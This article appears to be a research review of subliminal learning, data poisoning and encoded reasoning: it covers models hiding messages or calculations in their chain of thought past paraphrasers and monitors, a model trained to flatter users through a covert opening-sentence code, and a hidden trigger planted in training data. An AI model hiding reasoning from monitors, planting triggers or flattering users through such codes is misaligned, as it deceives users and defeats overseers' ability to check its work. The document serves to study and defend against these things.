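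One result seems to count against the steering-vector account. Draganov and colleagues tried to reproduce their effect by steering a teacher towards the target instead of instructing it. The steered answers openly praised the target, but most students mentioned it, or something closely related, less than 20 per cent of the time. However, the teacher was a small Gemma-3 model and the students were a larger Gemma-3 model and OLMo-2, so side effects specific to the teacher would not be expected to transfer to either. It is still puzzling that the open praise did not transfer better.

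Subliminal learning also depends on how the student is trained. Most of these experiments use LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original model unchanged. Nief and colleagues found that the effect was strongest with add-ons of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained the whole model. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer of preferences in three open models when they trained all the weights. This makes accidental transfer less likely in some kinds of training, but the data may still carry the trait. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, made small changes to the training and produced subliminal learning in models that had shown no sign of it.

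### What a rewrite can clean

Rewriting can remove signals from a dataset that the rewriter has no reason to reproduce, such as nonsense triggers and strange characters. A neutral rewriter from another model family should also remove much of the model-specific wording that subliminal learning relies on. One could test this directly by having such a model rewrite the dolphin-loving model's paraphrases and then training GPT-4.1 nano on the result.

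Building the rewriter and the student on different models is safer because it removes one way for the rewriter's own traits to reach the student. This protection is only partial. Phantom Transfer shows that traits can pass between model families when a model has some freedom over the content, and a rewriter that condenses or "improves" web pages has that freedom.

False claims need fact-checking, since a better paraphraser will preserve more of them. It will also preserve more of the triggers that are part of the content. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) used the user's name as a trigger. A teacher model told to answer in German wrote number lists for a user called Michael, and student models trained on those lists and ordinary lists for other users. The students then answered in German when a prompt mentioned Michael. Removing the name from the poisoned examples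 eliminated the effect, but a faithful paraphraser would normally keep a user's name.

### Evidence spread over thousands of examples

People who inspect a dataset usually judge one example at a time. Suppose an inspector flags 5 per cent of clean examples and 6 per cent of biased ones. A flag on one example is then almost no evidence of bias. But in a set of 10,000 examples, the inspector would flag about 500 if the set were clean, with a standard deviation of about 22, and about 600 if it were biased. A count of 600 is more than four standard deviations above the clean average, so it is strong evidence of bias. The comparison works only if the inspector knows the flag rate for clean data of the same kind.

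Training also adds up weak evidence, which is how lecture notes from MIT explain subliminal effects. Each example is weakly correlated with the trait, and over a large dataset these correlations can change a model's behaviour even if no example is related in meaning to the trait.

Single examples revealed little of the bias to the filters that Draganov and colleagues tested. When they told a language model exactly how the bias had got into the data and what the target was, it flagged only 1.4 to 5.8 per cent of the biased examples. They also trained a classifier on labelled examples to tell five datasets apart, one clean and one for each target. It was right 30 to 40 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. After the classifier had removed every example it did not label clean, GPT-4.1 mini still named three of the four targets in 34 to 56 per cent of its answers, but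 the preference for the fourth, Stalin, disappeared.

Filtering training data by its estimated influence has also had mixed results. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) tested methods that estimate which training examples or tokens are responsible for a behaviour. Removing divergence tokens worked best, but finding them requires comparing the teacher with others that have different biases, and a defender who doesn't know the hidden trait may not have those other teachers. Removing whole examples helped a good deal, but only in some cases.

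Hu and colleagues describe an extreme case, a method that selects from existing data the examples that best agree with a chosen instruction. Every example is genuine and unaltered, so the signal is entirely in which examples the dataset includes, and an inspector cannot find it by reading them one by one.

Hu and colleagues therefore examine the dataset as a whole, searching for the instruction that makes the teacher's answers most predictable. In theory, that is the instruction the teacher actually had. In tests on seemingly meaningless number lists from teachers instructed to love cats, dogs, eagles or owls, the method produced an instruction naming the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. It also found the instruction behind the selected data. These tests used the same model that had written or selected the data, and a defender may not have access to that model.

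Training a model on an entire suspicious dataset can fail to reveal a hidden trait if the trait appears only when other data is added. Clarke and colleagues trained a student only on 5,000 of the number lists for Michael, and it never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary lists for other users, it answered in German 72 per cent of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never in the control prompts. More training on the 5,000 lists alone did not have this effect. Their explanation is that the ordinary lists provide a contrast. Without them, nothing in the training data shows whether the German teacher's habits belong to the name or to the task.

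It is therefore worth testing the finished model as well as the data. When Draganov and colleagues directly questioned models with a hidden preference for Reagan, a judge flagged something odd in every evaluation, compared with 30 per cent of evaluations of a clean model. Direct questions were much less effective on models that showed their preference only after a trigger.

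## Does paraphrasing remove hidden messages from a model's reasoning?

Paraphrasing removes most of a message hidden in the wording of a model's reasoning. In the founding study, the best schemes got at most about 3 bits per kilobyte of text past a paraphraser. But paraphrasing can't remove a message that depends on what the reasoning says. Current models can hide short messages when asked to, but they rarely manage to reason in hidden form. When they do, a paraphrase would probably leave the code intact.

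### Why rewrite reasoning before the model has finished?

A language model can do only a limited amount of computation for each token. To solve a problem with many steps, it usually has to write down intermediate results and read them back, which gives a monitor something to check. Encoded reasoning would defeat the monitor, because the model could store an intermediate result in its choice of words and use it later, while the text seemed to be about something else.

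A developer can interfere with this by having a second model paraphrase a passage of reasoning after the first model writes it. The first model then continues from the paraphrase without seeing its original. It can still use any fact in the passage, such as the number of new bolts in the maintenance log, but it will usually lose a bit it stored in the word "large". Roger and Greenblatt suggest doing this at several points in a long chain of thought, so the model can carry very little hidden information from one passage to the next.

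Ordinary training could reward a model for hiding steps in its reasoning. Developers reward correct answers, but they may also penalise reasoning that is too long or that raters dislike. If a model needs a penalised step to reach a correct answer, it will score best by hiding that step.

### A model trained to use a code

To show that encoded reasoning is possible, Roger and Greenblatt trained GPT-3.5-Turbo to flatter users by giving the political answers they would prefer. The model had to do a small calculation to work out each user's politics from their biography. For example, a user might have been born in 1950 and like the president elected when they were 22. That was Richard Nixon, a Republican, so the flattering answer was the conservative one. When the model had to answer directly, it matched the user's views only 54 per cent of the time.

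Other copies of the model learned to begin with one of 18 bland sentences about weighing up the question, each standing for one US presidential election between 1952 and 2020. A reader would notice nothing odd, but the model could work out the year, record it in the opening sentence and then use it to choose an answer. This raised the match rate to an average of 80 per cent over six training runs, although in two of them the model did not learn to use the code accurately. Models trained to open with a random sentence from the same list did no better than those that answered directly, so the improvement came from the information in the sentence rather than the extra words.

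The 2,000 training examples in each run already contained the code, so the experiment shows that a model can learn to reason through a code, but not that it would invent one.

### Measuring what gets through

In their measurements, Roger and Greenblatt replaced the trained model with programs that used language models, mostly GPT-4, to hide messages as well as possible. If programs built to hide messages can't get many bits past a paraphraser, a model that has to discover its own code probably can't either. Each test had four steps.

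1. The program receives a question and a random string of bits, and produces an answer with the string hidden in it.
2. A paraphraser rewrites the answer.
3. A decoder that knows the scheme tries to recover the string.
4. GPT-4 compares the answers with reference answers, to check how much quality the hiding and the paraphrasing have cost.

If the decoder recovers the whole string of *n* bits in a fraction *f* of the answers, the estimated hidden information per answer is

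C = n − f log₂(1/f) − (1 − f) log₂((2ⁿ − 1)/(1 − f)).

For example, a 30-bit string that the decoder recovers 5 per cent of the time counts as about 1.2 bits. The formula treats a string with a single error as lost, so it can underestimate how much information gets through. Roger and Greenblatt tried two other estimates and got similar results.

Of the six schemes tested, two adapted the green-list watermark to carry a message and four relied on instructions to the model. Some hid several bits per answer without noticeably lowering its quality. After paraphrasing, almost all the schemes carried less than 2 bits per answer, and only those that lowered answer quality the most carried more than 1.

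The answers averaged between about 750 and 1,300 characters, so 2 bits per answer is between 1.5 and 2.7 bits per kilobyte, in line with the headline figure of 3. An answer from Llama 2 to a general question contained about 783 bits of random choice, and 2 bits are less than 0.3 per cent of that.

One of the schemes that survived best hid its message in made-up acronyms. A paraphraser may keep an acronym because it can't tell whether the term is real. Roger and Greenblatt estimate that if the paraphraser and the decoder each detect an *n*-bit message with probability *q*, independently of each other, about *nq*(1 − *q*) bits get through on average. With 30 bits and a 90 per cent chance of detection, that is 2.7 bits per answer, because the whole message gets through whenever the paraphraser misses it and the decoder detects it. Penalising suspicious-looking answers stopped the blatant version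 of this scheme, but a subtler version still got an average of 2 bits past the paraphraser, with a small loss in quality.

### A paraphraser that can't read the code

The method requires a paraphraser that cannot read the code. One that could read it might treat the hidden message as part of the meaning and express it again in the new wording. Roger and Greenblatt therefore used a weaker model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, to paraphrase GPT-4's text.

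Paraphrasing by a weaker model hardly damaged the stronger model's reasoning on the algebra problems. A paraphraser that also saw the question kept almost all of GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5-Turbo. Its paraphrases led to better results than new reasoning GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote with GPT-4's final answer as a hint, so they preserved more than the answer. On general instructions, paraphrasing reduced performance by the 8 per cent already mentioned. At the prices and speeds of October 2023, it would have made answers about 5 per cent more expensive and 50 per cent slower.

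These results may not hold if the most capable models become far more capable than the best model that can't read their codes. A paraphraser has to understand a text to know what it can safely change. In a computer program, for example, the order of two function calls may be arbitrary or essential. A paraphraser that can't tell which must either keep the order, which preserves anything hidden in it, or risk breaking the program.

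### Three bits per kilobyte over a long trace

An English word takes up about six characters, including the space after it, so a 1,000-word chain of thought is about 6 kilobytes long. It could carry 18 bits at this rate, enough to pick out one of 262,144 prearranged messages. Current models can write tens of thousands of words of reasoning, and 20,000 words could carry 360 bits. That is enough for 45 characters of ordinary computer text, such as a password or a short instruction. These estimates assume that a rate measured on answers of about one kilobyte also applies to much longer texts.

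Hidden reasoning is harder to fit into so little space than a hidden message, because each result has to be available in time for the next step. For example, a model secretly tracking a ball under one of five cups as they are moved around needs log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits to record the ball's position. At 3 bits per kilobyte, it would have to write about 130 words of innocent text for every move, and more to guard against errors. Roger and Greenblatt conclude that paraphrasing would make encoded reasoning mostly useless.

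That conclusion is fair for long calculations, but some harmful reasoning is very short. In the flattery experiment, the opening sentence recorded one of 18 years, which is 4.2 bits of information, while choosing between a liberal and a conservative answer took only one bit.

### Codes that arise in training

In 2024, Yohan Mathew and colleagues showed that models can develop a code without being given one. Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026), in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, describe the result as hidden messaging that emerged from reinforcement learning against a monitor. Reinforcement learning strengthens rewarded behaviour, and a model in this position is rewarded for getting its message across without the monitor noticing. Mathew and colleagues found that such messages could withstand both paraphrasing and monitoring.

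Models simply told to hide messages hide only small ones. *NEST* (Karpov, 2026) reports that the hidden messages in work by Mathew and colleagues contained up to about 4.6 bits, enough to pick one of 24 options. It also reports that when OpenAI's o1 colluded, it tended to drop hints in readable language instead of using a real code. Attempts to produce codes through training have had mixed results. In some, models learned to avoid forbidden words but still reasoned legibly, and in others they mainly learned to give misleading justifications.

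The most worrying case for a developer who relies on paraphrasing is when the same paraphraser rewrites a model's reasoning throughout reinforcement learning. The model will vary its phrasing at random, and some of that variation will happen to reflect intermediate results. If the paraphraser erases this information, the information can't help the model reach the right answer, so training doesn't reinforce it. But the paraphraser may leave some features unchanged, such as the order of lists. If the order of a list happens to hold something useful, the model will answer correctly slightly more often, and training will reinforce the habit. Over many rounds, this selects for codes that survive that particular paraphraser. StegaStamp's watermark was deliberately made more robust by the same process.

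Roger and Greenblatt avoid the problem by assuming the paraphraser "plays second", meaning developers finish training the main model before they train a paraphraser against it. Their limit of 3 bits per kilobyte therefore doesn't apply to a model trained with the paraphraser in place.

Nobody in these studies tested that situation, but parts of the argument have some support. Roger and Greenblatt cite CycleGAN, a 2017 image model that learned to convert pictures from one kind to another and back. Because it was rewarded for recovering the original accurately, it learned to hide information about the original in the converted picture, although its designers had not asked for this. In one experiment, Schulz and colleagues rewarded a model with 397 billion parameters only for the correct final answer to a hidden problem. The prompt described a code, but the reward did not depend on using it.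 Within 30 training steps the model was using the code to get every answer right, while a smaller model stayed at chance.

A developer could make such selection harder by switching between several paraphrasers during training and keeping another only for testing. A code would then have to survive all of them, which is much more likely if it is encoded in the text's meaning.

### What a rewrite has to keep

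Zhou and May (2026), in *Conceptual Steganography*, found that a message encoded in the kinds of reasoning steps a model uses survives paraphrase better than one encoded in keywords. The kind of step is part of the text's meaning, so a paraphrase that preserves the meaning must also preserve the message. For example, a model that has two equally good ways to check a calculation can hide one bit in its choice between them.

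A developer has to limit the model's choices or replace them to close such a channel. Roger and Greenblatt suggest penalising unusual choices, such as explaining an idea with an obscure example instead of the standard one. The paraphraser could also substitute its own example, but it would have to find one that is equally good, and it is supposed to be weaker than the model it paraphrases.

### Hiding a message and hiding a calculation

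Karpov tested 34 models on a task in which they only had to hide a given series of numbers in an answer to an everyday question. The first letters of the sentences had to encode the digits using a key. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, hiding a four-digit series without error in 54 per cent of attempts, but it never managed 16 digits. When the series consisted of eight one-digit numbers, it succeeded every time. A monitor that had no information about the code caught only about one in 100 of its answers with one-digit numbers.

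The eight-digit result is weaker evidence of capacity than of how well a model can control its wording while still writing a natural answer. The numbers always rose in equal steps, and eight one-digit numbers can do that only if they are consecutive, so very few series were possible.

Karpov then asked five models to solve hidden problems in the same way. The models could solve these problems with open reasoning but not by answering directly. As a comparison, the models wrote 400 full stops before answering, which gives them more computation but nowhere to store a result. An attempt counted as a success only if the model got the right answer, avoided detection, and had failed the same problem both when it answered directly and when it wrote the full stops. No model succeeded in more than 11 per cent of attempts at any type of problem, and in most cases there were no successes. Claude Opus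 4.6 solved 128 problems undetected only when it wrote the full stops, and none only when it used hidden reasoning.

Karpov relied on prompts, so it is still unclear whether training would unlock the ability. Schulz and colleagues tried both prompting and training. They compared encoded reasoning, which they call steganographic reasoning, with hiding a given message. Most of their codes hid information in the formatting of an answer to an ordinary question. One used a packing problem, in which the model tries several ways of filling a bag with weighted items and picks the best. The model can hide information in its choice of which combinations to try, because that choice hardly matters to the task.

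| How the models learned the code | Hiding a given message | Encoded reasoning in ordinary answers | Encoded reasoning in packing problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and examples in the prompt | Several models succeeded undetected | Essentially none did | One of nine models, GPT-5.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | About 100 steps | 69% of values correct after 760 steps, with chance at 50% | 100% within about 20 steps |
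| Training on worked examples | 300 to 2,100 steps | 900 to 10,200 steps in six cases, not learned in five | Much faster, but still slower than messages |

In ordinary answers, the models typically encoded the first few intermediate results correctly, but then their accuracy fell to chance. Schulz and colleagues think that the models worked out these first results internally and encoded them without using the code to reason further, which would make this hidden messaging rather than hidden reasoning. They suggest that the models struggle to read the last hidden value, calculate the next, encode it, and write a sensible sentence about something else all at the same time.

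GPT-5.5 did reason through the code in the packing problems. It tracked a hidden value correctly through all 24 steps, and its final answers were right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent without reasoning. Schulz and colleagues also changed one of the encoded values for several of the trained models. Beyond the first three or four steps, no successful model returned to the correct values, and most carried the error forward. This is good evidence that the models were using the values they had encoded.

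Schulz and colleagues did not paraphrase any of these texts, but retyping an answer in plain text would likely erase a code made of capitals, spacing or bold type. A faithful paraphrase of the reasoning on a packing problem would have to report the same attempts with the same items, so it would likely keep a code hidden in those attempts. Paraphrasing would therefore be weakest as a safeguard on packing problems, the one setting where models readily learned to hide their reasoning. Schulz and colleagues warn that the work of AI agents is full of similar arbitrary choices, such as the names of variables in a program. Some of these are easy to replace, because software can rename a variable consistently without understanding the program's purpose.

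These experiments also revise an earlier result. In 2025, Artur Zolkowski and colleagues found that leading models could pass hidden messages and saw slight signs of encoded reasoning. At best, the models tracked a two-state value through a few updates. Schulz and colleagues repeated that experiment and concluded that the small improvement was probably not encoded reasoning. However, their own results don't set a firm upper limit on what models can encode, because they could train only models below the frontier, and within each method the more capable model was the one that learned encoded reasoning.

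### Reasoning that never reaches the page

A model doesn't need to encode a reasoning step that it can take without writing anything. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that monitoring depends on are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

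凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes two relevant AISI results, although neither involves a code. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any reasoning. The previous maximum among tested models was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions, so the result doesn't show how often models leave content out unprompted.

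OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) also reports that models that are better at predicting text tend to reason better without writing, and that both reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over its chain of thought. Paraphrasing doesn't protect against either trend, because a faithful paraphrase also omits any step the model left out. A model that can do 40 minutes' worth of mathematics without writing also has much less need to hide intermediate results in text that will be paraphrased.

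## Can a paraphrase test show that a model's reasoning hides nothing?

A paraphrase test can't show that a model's reasoning hides nothing, but it can provide evidence against some kinds of hiding. If a model's reasoning is just as useful after a paraphrase, the model probably didn't depend on anything that the paraphraser changed, but it may have depended on something the paraphraser kept. Tests on Claude models found almost no loss from paraphrasing mathematical reasoning. But when researchers planted codes in the meaning of a text, even an aggressive paraphraser left them almost intact. Comparing a reader who knows the code with one who doesn't avoids some of these problems, but it needs two well-matched readers and a task that the hidden information affects.

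### Rewording the first few sentences

Language models often answer better after they write out their reasoning, and encoded reasoning could partly explain why. Lanham, Chen and colleagues tested this possibility in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), using a 175-billion-parameter assistant and eight sets of multiple-choice questions.

1. The assistant wrote its reasoning, which averaged four sentences.
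2. A language model paraphrased the first sentence, then the first two, and so on. It did not see the question, so it had no incentive to add reasoning that led to the right answer.
3. The assistant continued from the paraphrase to the end of its reasoning and chose an answer.

They didn't paraphrase the whole of the reasoning because its last sentences almost always state the answer, which the assistant would simply have repeated.

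Accuracy stayed close to its original level on almost every task, however many sentences Lanham and colleagues paraphrased. In another test, they replaced the reasoning with strings of dots, which gave the assistant extra computation but no content, and accuracy didn't rise. They concluded that neither the phrasing nor the extra computation was likely to explain why reasoning helped.

The paraphrase result is convincing mainly for one of the eight tasks, a set of algebra word problems on which reasoning raised accuracy from 28 to 43 per cent. On the other seven, reasoning raised accuracy by less than 5 percentage points or, in one case, lowered it. If half of the benefit had come from phrasing, a paraphrase would have lowered accuracy by 7 or 8 points on the algebra problems but by only about one point on a set of school science questions, a drop that would be easy to miss. On three tasks,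 the reasoning changed the assistant's answer less than 10 per cent of the time, so there was little effect for a paraphrase to disrupt.

The design also lets the assistant write the rest of its reasoning in its own words, so a code in those later sentences would not be paraphrased. Lanham and colleagues also point out that they had no independent way of knowing how the assistant really reached its answers, so they could only rule out explanations one at a time.

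### Training on paraphrased reasoning

In 2025, Fabien Roger, who co-wrote the study that measured hidden messages in bits per kilobyte, designed a test for models that reason at much greater length. Paraphrasing such a model's reasoning while it works can confuse it. In a preliminary trial, asking the model to divide its thoughts into marked blocks, without any paraphrasing, lowered its accuracy on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, by 7 per cent. Roger therefore trained new models on already paraphrased reasoning.

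1. Roger collected 10,000 pieces of mathematical reasoning with which an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reached correct answers.
2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrased each one, following rules that standardised the style. Roger discarded the roughly 10 per cent of cases in which the length changed by a quarter or more.
3. One copy of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's base model, the version from before it learned to reason through reinforcement learning, trained on the originals. Another copy trained on the paraphrases.
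4. Both copies then solved MATH problems, writing their own reasoning without a paraphraser.

Suppose Claude had learned to record a hidden bit by choosing between a numbered and a bulleted list, and to use that bit a few steps later. A student trained on the originals could learn to do the same. If the paraphraser turned every list into bullets, a student trained on the paraphrases couldn't learn the trick, and it should solve fewer problems than the first student if the trick helps solve them.

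The two students' scores differed by a little over one percentage point. Roger also trained a student with no reasoning and another that counted from 1 to 3,000 before it answered. Both did badly, and reasoning added more than 50 points overall. This result is much stronger than the earlier one because reasoning gave a large benefit that a paraphrase could have destroyed.

Roger roughly estimated how much encoded reasoning the test could have missed. If the paraphraser broke at least a fifth of any link between the style of the text and the later steps, the whole link contributed at most five times the observed difference, or about 7 points. But this assumes that a code becomes less useful in proportion to the damage. A code that repeated each bit several times could lose a fifth of its symbols and still work perfectly. Each score also had a sampling error of about one point, so the true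 difference could be 3 or 4 points, raising the estimate to between 15 and 20. Roger called the argument a sketch and said that a difference of about 5 points in a future model would be very concerning.

In a variant, Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrased the reasoning in several separate chunks, and the students did slightly worse. Chunking may have disrupted a code more thoroughly. A paraphraser working on a whole text could replace every numbered list with a bulleted one, which would preserve the code in a new form. Separate paraphrases are less likely to make the same swap every time. But the chunked paraphrases also had a less consistent style, which makes them harder to learn from, and Roger had not removed those that changed length. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

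The paraphraser may also have caused some of the loss by damaging the content. In one published example, Claude paused to double-check a correct result, and the paraphraser rewrote the pause as "This is wrong." Student models trained on such paraphrases sometimes wrote the same phrase after their own correct steps.

A good score after paraphrasing doesn't prove that the original model never used a code. Roger suggests that encoded reasoning could have helped Claude learn during reinforcement learning, even if a student model can imitate the resulting solutions without it. Roger was more worried about codes in the meaning of the reasoning than in its wording, though they seemed likely to be just as rare in current models.

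### What Anthropic's system cards conclude

Anthropic now uses this test when it assesses new models. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (a system card is the report a developer publishes about a new model) includes a section on ruling out encoded reasoning. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes the procedure in more detail. Claude Sonnet 4 paraphrased the reasoning in 11,000 mathematics transcripts, with new instructions that made it copy fewer long passages. The two students then attempted each problem from AIME 2025, a competition for strong school students, 16 times, and their scores were very similar.

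The competition's two papers contain only 30 problems, so each problem is worth 3.3 points. A difference as small as the one Roger found would therefore be hard to detect.

Anthropic concludes that people can probably understand most of the information Opus 4.6 uses in its mathematical reasoning. The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that the model didn't need what the paraphraser removed. Anthropic's conclusion also assumes that people can understand everything a paraphraser keeps. If a model hid a bit in its choice of which method to try first, a paraphraser would keep that choice, and a human reader would see only an ordinary attempt at the problem.

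The test also covers only mathematics, where a model has little to gain from hiding its reasoning. Anthropic tries not to let rewards depend on what the reasoning contains, but a technical error caused them to do so in fewer than 0.01 per cent of training episodes, all involving requests for long reports on topics related to misuse. So few episodes may have had no effect, but if they taught the model to hide something, a test on mathematics would probably not reveal it.

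Anthropic repeated the test for Claude Mythos Preview, using 9,000 transcripts and an internal set of mathematics problems, and again found very similar scores. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model adds that the likely absence of a code doesn't mean the model always writes down what a monitor needs to know. In another evaluation, models had to complete a harmful side task without alerting a monitor. Opus 4.6 mentioned the side task in its reasoning 26 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent for Opus 4.5. A paraphrase test can't detect what a model leaves out of its reasoning. In September 2026, Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5.1 as among the most capable models it had tested at controlling what its reasoning contains.

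### Six codes and two paraphrasers

Anwar and colleagues argue that the test is unreliable because it depends on a paraphraser removing every code while keeping all of the content. They checked this with the six codes in their loan summaries, two for each type of channel. Before paraphrasing, the decoder could read all six perfectly.

Besides the codes in the headings and in the words "employment" and "job", one code used numbered lists for English applicants and dashes for Welsh ones, and another used active sentences for English applicants and passive ones for Welsh ones. The two semantic codes changed what the summary said. In one, English applicants got a neutral summary and Welsh applicants got a sceptical memo with complaints about missing information, such as a credit history, that they were never asked for on the application form. In the other, the same education and job counted as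 strengths for English applicants and weaknesses for Welsh ones.

The mild paraphraser followed instructions adapted from Roger's and kept most details. The aggressive one was told to disturb every kind of code while keeping the meaning. The table shows how accurately the decoder still read each code, and how often a language model judged that the aggressive paraphraser had lost or changed relevant content, based on 100 summaries per code.

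| Code | Channel | Accuracy after mild paraphrase | Accuracy after aggressive paraphrase | Content damaged by aggressive paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals or lower case in headings | Structural | 100% | 61% | 12% |
| Numbered or dashed lists | Structural | 96% | 74% | 12% |
| "Employment" or "job" | Syntactic | 84% | 38% | 24% |
| Active or passive sentences | Syntactic | 50% | 52% | 16% |
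| Neutral summary or sceptical memo | Semantic | 100% | 95% | 19% |
| Same facts as strengths or weaknesses | Semantic | 100% | 100% | 14% |

The mild paraphraser removed only the code in active and passive sentences. It mostly rearranged existing phrases, so 27 to 54 per cent of the pairs of neighbouring words in its versions were new. The aggressive paraphraser produced 68 to 84 per cent new pairs. It disrupted all four codes in the form of the text and damaged the content more, but left the semantic codes, which are part of the meaning, almost untouched.

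### Why both possible results are ambiguous

If the student trained on paraphrases does as well as the student trained on originals, there may have been no code, or the code may have survived paraphrasing and both students could have learned it. Anwar and colleagues add that the base model might not learn a code from a limited number of examples, so neither student would benefit from it.

Roger's partial answer to this last objection is that the student trained on the original reasoning did almost as well as the model that wrote it. If the model's success had depended on a code that the student failed to learn, the student should have done much worse. This doesn't rule out a code that both students learned, or one that made little difference to the score.

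If the student trained on paraphrases does worse, the paraphraser may have removed a useful code. But the student could also do worse without any hidden reasoning, because the paraphraser garbled a calculation, dropped a step or produced a style that is hard for the base model to imitate.

Anwar and colleagues tested only the paraphrasing step, using a different paraphraser from Anthropic's, and didn't train new models on the paraphrased summaries. Their experiment shows that a paraphrase test can miss a code, but it provides no evidence that Claude uses one. Anthropic's results are still reassuring about the codes a paraphraser can remove. Other codes are less likely too, because Schulz and colleagues found it difficult to teach models to reason through a code.

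Running the whole procedure on a model with a planted code would show how much the test can detect. If a student trained on the originals used the code and a student trained on paraphrases could not, the test's result for a new model would be stronger evidence. Neither system card's account of the test describes such a run.

### How much a text helps each reader

Anwar and colleagues propose measuring the steganographic gap instead. It is the difference in *usable information* between a reader who knows the code and an equally able reader who doesn't. Usable information is how much a text improves a reader's performance on a chosen task:

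usable information = best score with the text − best score without it.

"Best" means the best that a reader with given abilities and knowledge could do. A French text has no usable information for someone who can't read French, however much it contains.

To measure the gap, Anwar and colleagues trained an uninformed reader to predict loan decisions from applicants' finances, using 1,500 ordinary loan summaries. It was right about 68 per cent of the time on new summaries, close to the best possible result.

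With the code that presents the same facts as strengths or weaknesses, the informed reader was right 100 per cent of the time and the uninformed reader 72 per cent. If each would be right half of the time without the summary, its usable information was 50 percentage points for the informed reader and 22 for the uninformed one. The gap is 28 points, and it would be the same for any score without the summary that both readers shared. Dividing the gap by the informed reader's 50 points gives 0.56, so the uninformed reader missed 56 per cent of the benefit.

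The gap can help distinguish removing a code from damaging the content. Damage to facts that both readers use should lower both scores and leave the gap about the same. Removing the code should lower only the informed reader's score, which closes the gap. The table gives the results in percentage points. Some differences are off by a point because of rounding.

| Code | Uninformed reader's accuracy on originals | Gap on originals | Gap after mild paraphrase | Gap after aggressive paraphrase |
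|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals or lower case in headings | 48% | 52 | 51 | 13 |
| Numbered or dashed lists | 66% | 34 | 29 | 8 |
| "Employment" or "job" | 73% | 28 | 12 | −32 |
| Active or passive sentences | 74% | 27 | −23 | −21 |
| Neutral summary or sceptical memo | 52% | 48 | 47 | 42 |
| Same facts as strengths or weaknesses | 72% | 28 | 29 | 30 |

The comparison detected all six codes in the originals. For the semantic codes, the gap in accuracy between the informed and uninformed readers hardly changed after paraphrasing, so the codes had survived. For the others, the aggressive paraphrase closed most of the gap or reversed it. The uninformed reader's accuracy never changed by more than 2.7 points, so almost all of the change came from the informed reader. Damage to the facts can't explain much of the fall in the informed reader's accuracy, unless it affected only that reader.

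The negative gaps indicate that the measurement was imperfect. A reader who knows a code can always ignore it, so once the code is gone, an ideal informed reader should do as well as an uninformed one, and the gap should be about zero. But the informed readers in this experiment had learned to rely on the code instead of the finances. After the mild paraphraser removed the code based on active and passive sentences, the informed reader could only guess, while the uninformed reader could still judge the finances.

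### Finding a fair uninformed reader

The uninformed reader must be as good at the task as the informed one, apart from not knowing the code. If it struggles for another reason, the gap between them will be too large. This happened with the code in the headings. The encoded summaries were long and analytical, but the uninformed reader had trained on short lists, and the unfamiliar style led it to approve nearly everyone. When Anwar and colleagues had it rewrite each summary in its own style before deciding, its accuracy rose from 48 to 65 per cent, which reduced the gap from 52 to about 35 points. The 13-point gap that remained after the aggressive paraphrase may therefore also have come from this reader's difficulty with the style.

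Rewriting the sceptical memos left the gap at about 50 points. The memos contained all the important financial facts, but also misleading complaints about missing information. The informed reader had learned to treat these complaints as a sign of nationality, while the uninformed reader took them seriously. Anwar and colleagues therefore think the gap is probably not an overestimate. But it combines the help that the code gave one reader with the harm that the complaints did to the other, so it measures more than the amount of hidden information.

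A third experiment shows how much the result depends on what the uninformed reader already knows. Models tracked a coin through a series of flips and learned to write codewords instead of "heads" and "tails". One model used "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails, and a second used those words plus "East" and "West" as alternatives. A reader that knew none of the codewords missed 70 per cent of the benefit the first model got from its reasoning. A reader that knew "Sun" and "Moon" missed only 29 per cent of the second model's benefit. Each reader faced two unfamiliar words, but the one that knew half of the code could apparently work out much of the rest.

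Uninformed readers also recovered the codewords more often as Anwar and colleagues let them reason for longer about the coin flips, and the gap shrank. A gap measured with readers that reason only briefly can therefore include information that a monitor would find by reasoning for longer.

When the model being tested is new, it isn't obvious which model should serve as the uninformed reader. A weaker model might fail to follow ordinary reasoning, which would make the gap too large. An earlier model from the same developer might share the code, which would make the gap too small. For example, Opus 4.6 began its training on reasoning written largely by Opus 4.5, so Opus 4.5 could already be able to read any code it passed on. Anwar and colleagues suggest using several readers of different ability. A gap that remains with very capable readers is better evidence of a code than one that appears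 only with a weak reader.

### Choosing the task

The comparison can find only information that affects the chosen task. Anwar and colleagues demonstrated this by encoding words in a model's reasoning, replacing each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet, and leaving the numbers unchanged. When readers used the text to predict the answer to a problem, the gap was near zero because the numbers were enough. But when they had to say whether the text mentioned that the model was being tested, the gap grew sharply as more words were encoded.

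The gap therefore depends on how much the hidden information affects the outcome, unlike a measure in bits per kilobyte. One hidden bit can produce a large gap if it decides the outcome, while a long hidden message produces none if it is irrelevant to the task. This suits a developer with a particular danger in mind, such as reasoning that helps a model pass a test dishonestly, but it could miss a danger that nobody has thought to test for. It would also miss a message that a model acts on only after the evaluation ends.

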